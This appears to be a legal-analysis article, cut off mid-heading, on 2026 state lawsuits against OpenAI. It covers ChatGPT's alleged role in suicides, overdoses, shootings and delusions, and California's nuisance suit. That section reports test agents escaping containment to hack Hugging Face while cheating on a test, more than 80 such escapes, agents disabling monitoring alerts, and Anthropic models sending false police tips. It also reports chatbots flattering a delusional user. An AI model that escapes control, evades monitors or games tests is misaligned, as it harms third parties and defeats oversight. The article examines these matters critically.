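Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the chatbot helped him plan his death, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and wrote his suicide note. Florida bases all of this on the lawsuit his parents filed in August 2025, which quotes his chat logs. But their original complaint alleges only that ChatGPT offered to write a first draft of the note.

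OpenAI answered the parents in November 2025. It said the full logs show ChatGPT directing Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had got around its safeguards. Both accounts of the logs could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have urged him to seek help in some messages and helped him plan his death in others.

Zane Shamblin died in Texas in July 2025, at age 23. Florida alleges that he repeatedly told ChatGPT he had a gun and was preparing for his final moments, and that it responded "I'm not here to stop you." The state relies on a report by CNN, whose journalists read nearly 70 pages of the last conversation. Because they have no stake in the case, this is better evidence than a quotation in a lawsuit. CNN also reported that ChatGPT gave Shamblin a crisis line number, but only after more than four hours. OpenAI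 called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

Experiments partly support the logs. Florida cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds in 2025 and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They sent 60 prompts repeatedly and classed 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful. The results show that the safeguards were easy to get past. But the group wrote the prompts to find weaknesses and judged the responses itself, so the 53% doesn't indicate how often an ordinary teenager would see harmful responses.

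Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND research institute found more reassuring results in the same year. They had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then asked ChatGPT and two rival chatbots each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the riskiest group, though all three were inconsistent on medium-risk questions. But McBain's team asked single questions, whereas Shamblin talked to ChatGPT for hours and Raine for months. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

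Together, this is strong evidence that the ChatGPT of 2025 could respond very badly to a suicidal user, and OpenAI hardly disputes it. It is much harder to know whether Raine or Shamblin would have survived without ChatGPT, because the logs record what they read and wrote but not what they would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation.

### Drug and medical advice

Sam Nelson died in May 2025. Texas and Florida allege that ChatGPT had told him he could safely combine a herbal supplement with an anti-anxiety drug. Florida also alleges that it gave him tips on getting a stronger high and never suggested that the combination could kill him. Both states rely on his parents' lawsuit, which Florida cites through a news article.

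Texas and Florida call Nelson a Texas teenager, but the news site SFGate, which reported his death in January 2026, called him a Californian. The discrepancy could matter to Texas, which presents him as one of the Texans that OpenAI harmed. PPC Land describes him as a 19-year-old college student. Because he was an adult, his case provides little evidence about age checks or parental controls.

Nelson's death may have the simplest causal explanation of any in the complaints. A person who asks whether two substances are safe together is asking for a fact to act on, and a wrong answer can kill someone who had no wish to die. OpenAI could still argue that he would have taken them anyway, or that he had also taken other things. A court would want to compare the toxicology report with the logs.

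Florida has a good experiment to support its claims about medical advice more generally. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Some had the help of one of three AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rest used whatever source they liked. The models on their own named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them named one less than 35% of the time, which was no better than the rest. The people using the models often left out symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

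Florida reports this result fairly. It helps the deception claim, because OpenAI advertises ChatGPT for managing one's health. It helps less with the claim that ChatGPT injures people, because the participants who used AI did about as well, on average, as they would have without it.

### Help with violence

On 17 April 2025 a student at Florida State University killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and injured six other people. Florida alleges that he had asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring him notoriety and what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and that ChatGPT discussed both. ChatGPT also answered his practical questions about the student union and his handgun, and Florida uses those answers in its product claims.

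Florida mostly quotes these exchanges from a lawsuit that a victim's widow filed in May 2026, even though its own prosecutors had already reviewed the gunman's logs for the criminal investigation. If the case goes to trial, Florida can use the logs themselves and should have no trouble proving what ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage the crime. Keller Postman (2026), the firm that represents Florida, contrasts "static content available elsewhere on the internet" with a chatbot that generates its own. This contrast has some merit. Unlike a web page about a campus building, ChatGPT had access to the user's earlier questions about mass shootings, at least within the same conversation. A human assistant with that history would have become suspicious. But this shows only that ChatGPT *should* have refused.

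The Tumbler Ridge shooting took place in British Columbia on 10 February 2026. Texas and Florida allege in a single sentence that Jesse Van Rootselaar killed nine people after "extensive conversations with ChatGPT". Florida cites no source for this. The Canadian police count of nine dead includes Van Rootselaar, so there were eight victims.

That sentence leaves out the most important fact, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2026, that OpenAI's staff had noticed the account months before the shooting because of conversations about gun violence. They debated whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. According to Bot Mutiny, British Columbia alleges in its own suit that a warning could have prevented the shooting. This is far better evidence of what OpenAI knew than anything Florida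 pleads about Tumbler Ridge. However, it concerns one dangerous user, and failing to warn the police is a different wrong from misleading advertising.

Florida describes other cases more briefly. In one, a man killed his mother and himself in 2025 after ChatGPT had agreed with his suspicions of her. In another, two University of South Florida students were killed in 2026, and the state alleges that the suspect used ChatGPT to plot the killings and got advice from it on avoiding detection. Florida also cites a *Mother Jones* reporter who pretended to be planning a mass shooting and, in May 2026, published the advice on weapons that ChatGPT gave. OpenAI had by then retired GPT-4o, the model Florida blames for many of the earlier incidents, so if the reporter used a current model, the problem did not end with GPT-4o.

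### Emotional dependence and delusion

Florida's most detailed example of delusion is the case of Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. Over several weeks in 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it assured him that it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later went through the logs and, by Florida's account, found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Brooks recovered when he learned that the discovery was nonsense, and he is suing OpenAI.

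These logs are good evidence of how the chatbot behaved with one man. Florida generalises from them by citing a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Those conversations may not be typical, because users had chosen to share them by public link. A high rate of "yes" also doesn't prove flattery, since "yes" is the right answer to many requests.

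For its claim about dependence, Florida has a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports on 981 adults who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But time spent was not randomly assigned, so this result doesn't show that heavier use caused the harm.

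But participants chose how much time to spend with ChatGPT, rather than being assigned an amount at random. The trial therefore can't show whether using ChatGPT more made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more. Florida accurately says that those who spent more time were lonelier, but that finding alone isn't enough to support the state's claim of harm. The trial may be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew, because several of its authors worked there and the company had the results in March 2025.

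Florida's evidence about teenagers is weaker, mainly because much of it concerns other products. Florida says that researchers at Drexel University found signs of addiction to "AI such as ChatGPT", but they analysed 318 Reddit posts by self-described teenagers in a forum for users of Character.AI. Florida also quotes an exchange from Stanford research in which a chatbot encouraged a girl who was hearing voices to go into the woods. That exchange came from a test of AI companion apps, not ChatGPT. Both Texas and Florida cite a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, which found that one in three teenagers used AI companions for social interaction and relationships. The survey measured how common this use was, but doesn't show that it harmed anyone.

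### Loss of critical thinking

The claim that ChatGPT weakens its users' minds rests mainly on a small experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write short essays, a third of them using ChatGPT, a third using a search engine and a third using neither. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain and found weaker connectivity in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, which is the source of Florida's 83% figure.

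Unsurprisingly, people remember less of an essay that software largely wrote for them. The experiment shows that they put less effort into the task, but Florida needs evidence of a lasting decline in ability. Only 18 people came back for the fourth session, in which the researchers switched the groups to look for such an effect. The researchers have asked journalists not to describe their findings as brain damage or harm.

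Florida also says a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft found that excessive use of AI "leads to" weaker judgment. The study was a survey of 319 office workers, who reported their own effort and confidence. It can show that people who trust AI more say they think less critically about its work, but not which came first. Of the six kinds of harm, this one has the least support so far, which is probably why reports of the October suits do not mention it.

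### Children's data

The states' claims about children's data depend much less on individual tragedies. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13, that OpenAI collects what they type from the first message even if they have no account, and that a memory feature stores personal details for later conversations. A court can check how ChatGPT handles data by examining OpenAI's documents and questioning its engineers. The number of users under 13 is an estimate. Florida cites research in which 20% of preteens, and 9% of children aged eight and nine, used some kind of AI chatbot, not necessarily ChatGPT.

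OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The terms of use contain this rule, but the states allege that OpenAI does too little to enforce it.

### How many users are in crisis?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that about 0.15% show signs of unusual emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and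 0.07% is about 560,000.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. The numbers do show the scale of OpenAI's responsibility. Even if ChatGPT responds well to 99% of the people who mention suicidal plans, it fails 12,000 of them a week. OpenAI's tests suggested a higher failure rate. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%.

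Sidse Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the medical records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose use of chatbots had possibly harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher because doctors rarely ask about chatbots. However, in any one of the 38 cases, the illness might have taken the same course without the chatbot.

There is also evidence that a chatbot can help. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, much more than among people on the waiting list. Clinicians wrote Therabot's training material and staff monitored its messages, so the result doesn't apply to ChatGPT. The trial could instead help Florida, whose product claims need an example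 of a safer design.

### What OpenAI knew, and whether it hid it

Florida can show fairly easily that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could be dangerous. The state quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might produce content such as "advice on committing crimes". But OpenAI published the report, which makes it harder for Florida to prove that the company concealed the danger.

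Florida also relies on OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o had given responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", which the state connects to Raine and others who used the model. But OpenAI was writing about an update that it released on 25 April, two weeks after Raine died, and withdrew within days. The admission shows that OpenAI recognised flattery as a fault, but not that it had recognised the fault in the version Raine used.

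Other evidence is more promising. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. Florida quotes a member of the team that tested GPT-4o before its release, who called the testing "squeezed". It also quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Both statements come from press reports, and the states will need the internal messages behind them.

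The concealment case is weakest if it depends on proving that OpenAI told nobody about the dangers, because OpenAI disclosed many of them in technical reports and blog posts. But few parents read technical reports, and OpenAI told parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default. A state could still win by focusing on the difference between what OpenAI told parents and what it disclosed elsewhere, which is the strongest form of the case.

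### Do the protections for teenagers work?

OpenAI responds to all the claims about children mainly by saying that it has changed the product. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Raine's parents sued. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active, and applying stricter settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors. On 18 August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, with alerts to parents about dangerous conversations, a study mode that parents can control, and less "friend"-like behaviour.

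Florida sued before this launch, and Fortune notes that the events alleged in the October suits may all predate it too. The states said it was far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Florida's claim that free ChatGPT has no gatekeeping "whatsoever" does not account for age prediction, though estimating a user's age is much weaker than verifying it.

OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media told the Associated Press, in the report AsiaOne carried, that a chatbot can do a pupil's homework in seconds, so 15 minutes can matter a great deal. She also doubted whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. The average would also barely change if a small number of teenagers talked to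 ChatGPT for hours every night, and the lawsuits are about such teenagers.

The best independent test so far is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed or got worse. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts about those conversations. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now, which is close to what Texas wants a court to order.

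Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026) adds that ChatGPT failed on three of the institute's five most serious categories of harm. OpenAI had largely removed the follow-up questions that keep people chatting from the teen version, but ChatGPT still encouraged users to stay in other ways, even when the simulated teenager was in crisis. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. It may be right about the new accounts, if its systems need some history before they react, but a parent who has just linked an account would not know that. In November the institute's director, Tom Siegel, still said that teenagers can easily bypass the parental controls and the study mode, according to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026).

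These tests could be stronger evidence for the deception claims than the deaths are. Although nobody can test how Adam Raine's last months would have gone without ChatGPT, a court-appointed expert can repeat these tests by linking two accounts, typing the same messages and checking whether the parent gets an alert.

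## Why does California sue over AI agents in testing?

California is suing over how OpenAI develops and tests its models, not over how ChatGPT treats its users. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company experimented with AI agents it could not contain and did not watch closely enough. He says this endangered people who depend on computers that an agent might break into, such as those at hospitals and schools, whether or not they use ChatGPT.

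The California Attorney General describes the danger broadly, as one to "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection". He claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and he also sues, more unusually, for public nuisance. Governments once brought public nuisance cases mostly over problems like blocked roads and foul-smelling factories.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

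The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents in contact with one another went on to attack Hugging Face. They took some 17,600 separate actions in about two and a half days, or nearly five a minute.

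The agents were trying to cheat on a test OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers, and OpenAI said that the agents found them, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

The known damage at Hugging Face was limited. The company said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications its customers use, as Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, but it presumably meant its own customers' data. Nvidia still bought Hugging Face in September for about $13 billion.

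Hugging Face detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Reuters reported that OpenAI had failed to notice for a week. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the public on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". In a fuller report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the agents had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

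OpenAI doesn't dispute the central event, so Bonta is in a better position than the states that must prove how a chatbot affected somebody's state of mind. The dispute is over what OpenAI knew beforehand. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If OpenAI missed the signs, its monitoring was poor, but if its staff saw them and carried on, Bonta has much better support for his allegation that it knowingly endangered the public. He will need internal messages or logs to prove that they did.

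### More than 80 incidents

Bonta says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, while Focal News, in *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), puts the number at 28.

Focal News reports that the complaint's unnamed victims include a law enforcement agency, a federal agency, city and state bodies, foreign governments, schools and small businesses. Bonta also alleges that agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and that a large group of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

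Some incidents became public through the press. According to September news reports, OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites these reports. A group of nonprofits filed the complaint in San Francisco four days before Bonta sued in the same court.

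The figure of 80 incidents shows that containment failed often, but it gives little indication of how much harm the failures did. Bonta told reporters that the incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", which suggests that each one reached somebody else's computers. But an agent that opens a web page it should not have opened would count as one incident, and so would 700 agents that attack a company for two and a half days. Bonta says he can't tell how much harm was done either, because OpenAI would not give him the details.

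Bonta also relies on what OpenAI has published since the summer. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta notes that the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Headwaters Wire adds that Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

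### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents and has acted on them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. Xinhua reports that the changes include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. On 25 September, OpenAI also announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October.

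Pusateri also objected that California "appears to single out" OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The objection has some merit. The nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and two of the incidents in their complaint involve Anthropic's models. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got past a paywall to reach data on Georgia's vote count. Weak oversight also seems to be common. Johnson, in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

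However, a company can't usually defend itself by saying its competitors do the same thing. A court might consider industry practice when deciding whether OpenAI behaved reasonably, but if the whole industry tests dangerous models carelessly, that is also a reason to sue more companies. No other company is known to have had an incident as large as the one at Hugging Face.

### From the August letter to the November suit

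Other states reacted before California did. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues demanded that OpenAI halt its hacking tests. They also told the company to preserve documents on eleven subjects, including any earlier intrusions by its agents and any complaints about the safety of its tests, and not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law and mentioned consumer protection and data privacy statutes, but did not identify a specific violation.

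The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in the incident. This is misleading, because OpenAI had not released the more capable of the two models to anyone. When a company releases a product, consumer protection law gives a state an obvious way to challenge what the company told buyers. Here, the states needed a law that also covers what a company does in its own laboratory.

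Alabama tried consumer protection law anyway. In August, the state's attorney general issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, which made sixteen demands. The state wanted the names of everyone involved in the test and of every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. It also asked for documents showing all the "damage, harm, and loss" that anyone had suffered in the July break-in. Full documentation of that harm would be very useful to California, whose nuisance claim depends partly on how serious it was.

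Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Federal regulators were also looking into the matter. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2026) mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

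Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, complaining that OpenAI had provided little in response. OpenAI may say that this was a short time to produce records of 80 incidents, some of which presumably contain security details that would be unwise to circulate. The lawsuit lets Bonta ask a judge to order the company to hand over evidence, and the judge can penalise it for refusing.

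The eight-state suits, including Arizona's, also mention the break-in, and Iowa's has a separate count over the testing of agents. Neither of Texas's two claims depends on it, and Florida sued seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

### What California must prove to establish a public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Under California's *Civil Code*, a nuisance includes anything harmful to health, or anything that obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life. It is public if it affects a whole community or neighbourhood, or "any considerable number of persons", at the same time. Bonta has to establish the claim in four steps.

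Blocking a public road interferes with a public right, because everyone in the town is entitled to use it, whereas only the neighbour can complain if someone blocks a neighbour's driveway. The break-in at Hugging Face seems closer to the driveway case, because the agents entered one company's computers, so Bonta emphasises how many others were at risk. He describes the internet as something governments, businesses and ordinary people all rely on, and says the agents have attacked databases of code that "powers countless applications". OpenAI can answer that the internet consists largely of privately owned computers, and that many owners' private rights don't add up to a public right.

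**Unreasonable interference.** In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about street gangs in San Jose, the California Supreme Court held that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A court decides whether it is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of what the defendant was doing.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that its tests have social value, because a developer needs to know how well a model can hack before deciding whether to release it, and can't learn this from a model that refuses to try. A realistic test therefore requires removing some of the protections that OpenAI builds into its released models, though Bonta objects to their removal from experimental ones. His argument about containment and monitoring is stronger, because OpenAI could have run the same tests in a more secure environment, with somebody watching, without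 reducing their value to the public.

OpenAI's later improvements suggest that this was feasible. Bonta may not be able to use them to prove fault, though, because California's rules of evidence generally don't let a plaintiff use precautions a defendant took after the event to show that it was to blame. Courts adopted that rule so that companies would not be afraid to fix things.

To prove causation, California must show that OpenAI created the nuisance or helped to create it, and that its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. This is probably the easiest step for California, because OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran the agents, and no customer or criminal played a part in the break-in. OpenAI could say that it never told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which seems to be true, but a company can be responsible for a hazard it released by accident. Bonta alleges that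 the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI already knew about how its models behave.

If the state proves a nuisance, the court can order the defendant to abate it, which means to end it or remove the danger. Unlike damages, which compensate for past harm, abatement deals with harm that is still to come. OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed its test environments, so there is nothing left to abate. Bonta would reply that OpenAI was still reporting problems with its monitoring in October, and that nobody outside the company knows enough about the 80 incidents to say whether the fixes work.

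### Lead paint in California and opioids in Oklahoma

Two modern cases, in which governments tried to use public nuisance against large industries, show how differently courts can apply these steps.

In 2000, Santa Clara County sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier. Nine other cities and counties joined the case, which they brought in the name of the people of California. After a trial in 2013, a judge ordered three companies, ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find and remove lead paint in homes. An appeals court largely upheld the decision in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), but limited it to houses built before 1951, because the evidence did not show that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after that. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

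The court treated housing as an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and held that the public has a shared interest in children being safe at home. It rejected the companies' argument that the inside of a private house has nothing to do with public rights. It held the companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous to children. Making or selling the paint would not have been enough on its own.

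Oklahoma's attorney general made a similar argument about opioid painkillers. In 2019 a trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson had created a public nuisance through misleading marketing, and ordered it to pay $465 million towards treatment and prevention. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to one in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). The majority's main reasons were that making and selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer doesn't control the product after selling it, and that nuisance law could make manufacturers liable for their products forever. The court thought the legislature should decide how to deal with such problems.

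Bonta's case avoids most of these objections because it concerns agents running in OpenAI's own research programme, rather than a product the company had sold and no longer controlled. OpenAI can still change how it runs its tests, whereas Johnson & Johnson could not recall pills that patients had already swallowed. In this respect the facts are closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory that leaks fumes, than those of the paint or opioid cases were.

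Suing in California also helps him. A trial judge in San Francisco must follow *ConAgra* unless a higher court or another appeals court has taken a different view, and doesn't have to follow Oklahoma's courts. If housing is an essential community resource, the internet could reasonably be called one too. But *ConAgra* doesn't guarantee a win. In 2021 a judge in Orange County, California, rejected a nuisance claim against four groups of opioid makers because the local governments had not shown how many of the prescriptions were medically inappropriate. Even under California's more generous law, a government needs detailed evidence linking the defendant's conduct to the harm.

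### Does a risk count as an interference?

The weakest part of California's claim is the extent of the harm so far. Lead paint had poisoned many thousands of children by the time of the trial, and Oklahoma could point to thousands of deaths from opioids. OpenAI's agents accessed five datasets at Hugging Face, and what they did to other organisations remains largely unknown. Nobody is known to have been injured. Bonta is mostly worried about what a more capable group of agents might do next time.

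A danger can itself be a nuisance. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often cite, gives the example of storing explosives in the middle of a city. The explosives interfere with public safety even if they don't explode, because people nearby have to live with a risk they didn't choose and can't control. Similarly, the lead-paint fund was meant to pay for making homes safe before more children were poisoned.

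Judges will sometimes stop a threatened nuisance before anyone is hurt, but they generally want evidence that the harm is likely and not just conceivable. Everybody knows what happens when explosives go off, but it's much harder to say how likely an escaped AI agent is to shut down a hospital, or how much damage it would do. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. They are well placed to assess that risk, but OpenAI will no doubt find experts who disagree, and a judge may hesitate to decide between them.

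Another concern is that if a risk of serious harm were enough for a nuisance case, a state could sue over almost any dangerous research, including work on viruses that has been done safely for years. Judges would then have to decide how scientists should run their laboratories.

Bonta doesn't need to go that far, because he can point to incidents that have already happened. A court could accept that OpenAI may do dangerous research and still find it unreasonable to keep doing it in test environments that have failed more than 80 times. On this view, the incidents are interferences in themselves, some perhaps minor, and also evidence that there will be more. This seems a stronger argument than the one about catastrophe, because a court can examine the record of what happened.

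The strength of California's claim will depend on what the other incidents turn out to be. If most were like the Hugging Face break-in, California would have a pattern of attacks on organisations across society, and the claim would look strong. If nearly all involved an agent briefly reaching a website without permission, OpenAI could fairly say that there was no *substantial* interference with anyone's rights, and that Bonta had one serious incident and many minor ones.

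The California Attorney General's Office suggests another kind of harm when it says that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. A school district that paid for extra security because of escaped agents would have suffered a loss even if no agent ever reached it. But school districts also need protection from human hackers, so it would be hard to work out how much of the cost is due to OpenAI.

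### Florida's nuisance claim

Florida also pleads public nuisance, as the last of its ten counts, but on quite different facts. In the complaint, the Attorney General asks the court to "abate what has become a dangerous public nuisance", meaning ChatGPT's effects on its users and their victims. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* mentions Adam Raine's suicide and the Florida State University shooting among the harms in the suit.

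This is much closer to the opioid case. OpenAI offers a lawful product, people choose to use it, and some of them are harmed or harm others. A court could easily hold, as Oklahoma's did, that these are injuries to individuals and not to a right the public shares, and that product liability law already deals with them. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance claim against gun makers, which it regarded as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts.

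Florida can argue that OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT after a customer starts using it, an argument that opponents of gun makers and drug makers could not make about those companies' products. OpenAI runs the model on computers it operates and can change the chatbot's behaviour for everybody at once. This weakens the objection about control, but Florida would still have to explain why a private conversation between one person and a chatbot is a public matter. California has less trouble with that step because the organisations its complaint describes had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

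## Who are the defendants, and why do Texas and Florida sue Sam Altman personally?

California sues two OpenAI organisations and Florida sues five. Texas also sues several, according to Bot Mutiny. The organisations belong to the same group, but each is a separate legal person, so a state has to prove its case against each one. Texas and Florida also sue Sam Altman, who could owe penalties personally if they win.

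### What the OpenAI companies do

OpenAI's original nonprofit set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and limited investors' returns to a hundred times what they put in. A reorganisation in October 2025 removed that limit. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Below it is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026), gives each of the five a role:

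| Entity | Role, according to Florida | Does California sue it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent; sets safety policy and publishes the rules for how the models should behave | Yes |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company; builds, markets and distributes ChatGPT | Yes |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Subsidiary of OpenAI Group; owns the core technology | No |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo | No |
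| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Develops ChatGPT commercially and manages its subscriptions | No |

Outsiders disagree about OpenAI's corporate structure. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a private complaint, treats OpenAI OpCo as the former name of OpenAI Group, whereas Florida sues them as two companies. A state that sued only one company might later find out that a different one ran ChatGPT. Suing them all avoids that risk and stops each company from blaming another that isn't in court.

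Suing an additional defendant can also increase the amount a state recovers. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reports, so if each of its two defendants committed a thousand violations, they would owe $5 million in total, compared with $2.5 million for one defendant.

Owning a subsidiary doesn't normally make a company liable for what the subsidiary does. Florida has a straightforward case against OpenAI Group and OpenAI OpCo, which it says make and sell ChatGPT. It says much less about the other two for-profit companies. It alleges that OpenAI Holdings "directly profits" from the technology and that OpenAI Global "benefits" from its subsidiary's work, but neither of those is a deceptive act.

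The Foundation is a more natural defendant, especially for California, whose case is about poor oversight of testing. Under the 2025 reorganisation, the Foundation kept the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Rob Bonta's office, which supervises charities in California, agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI made commitments about safety. Bonta can therefore argue that the Foundation was responsible for making OpenAI test more carefully and had the power to do so.

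### Which states name Altman?

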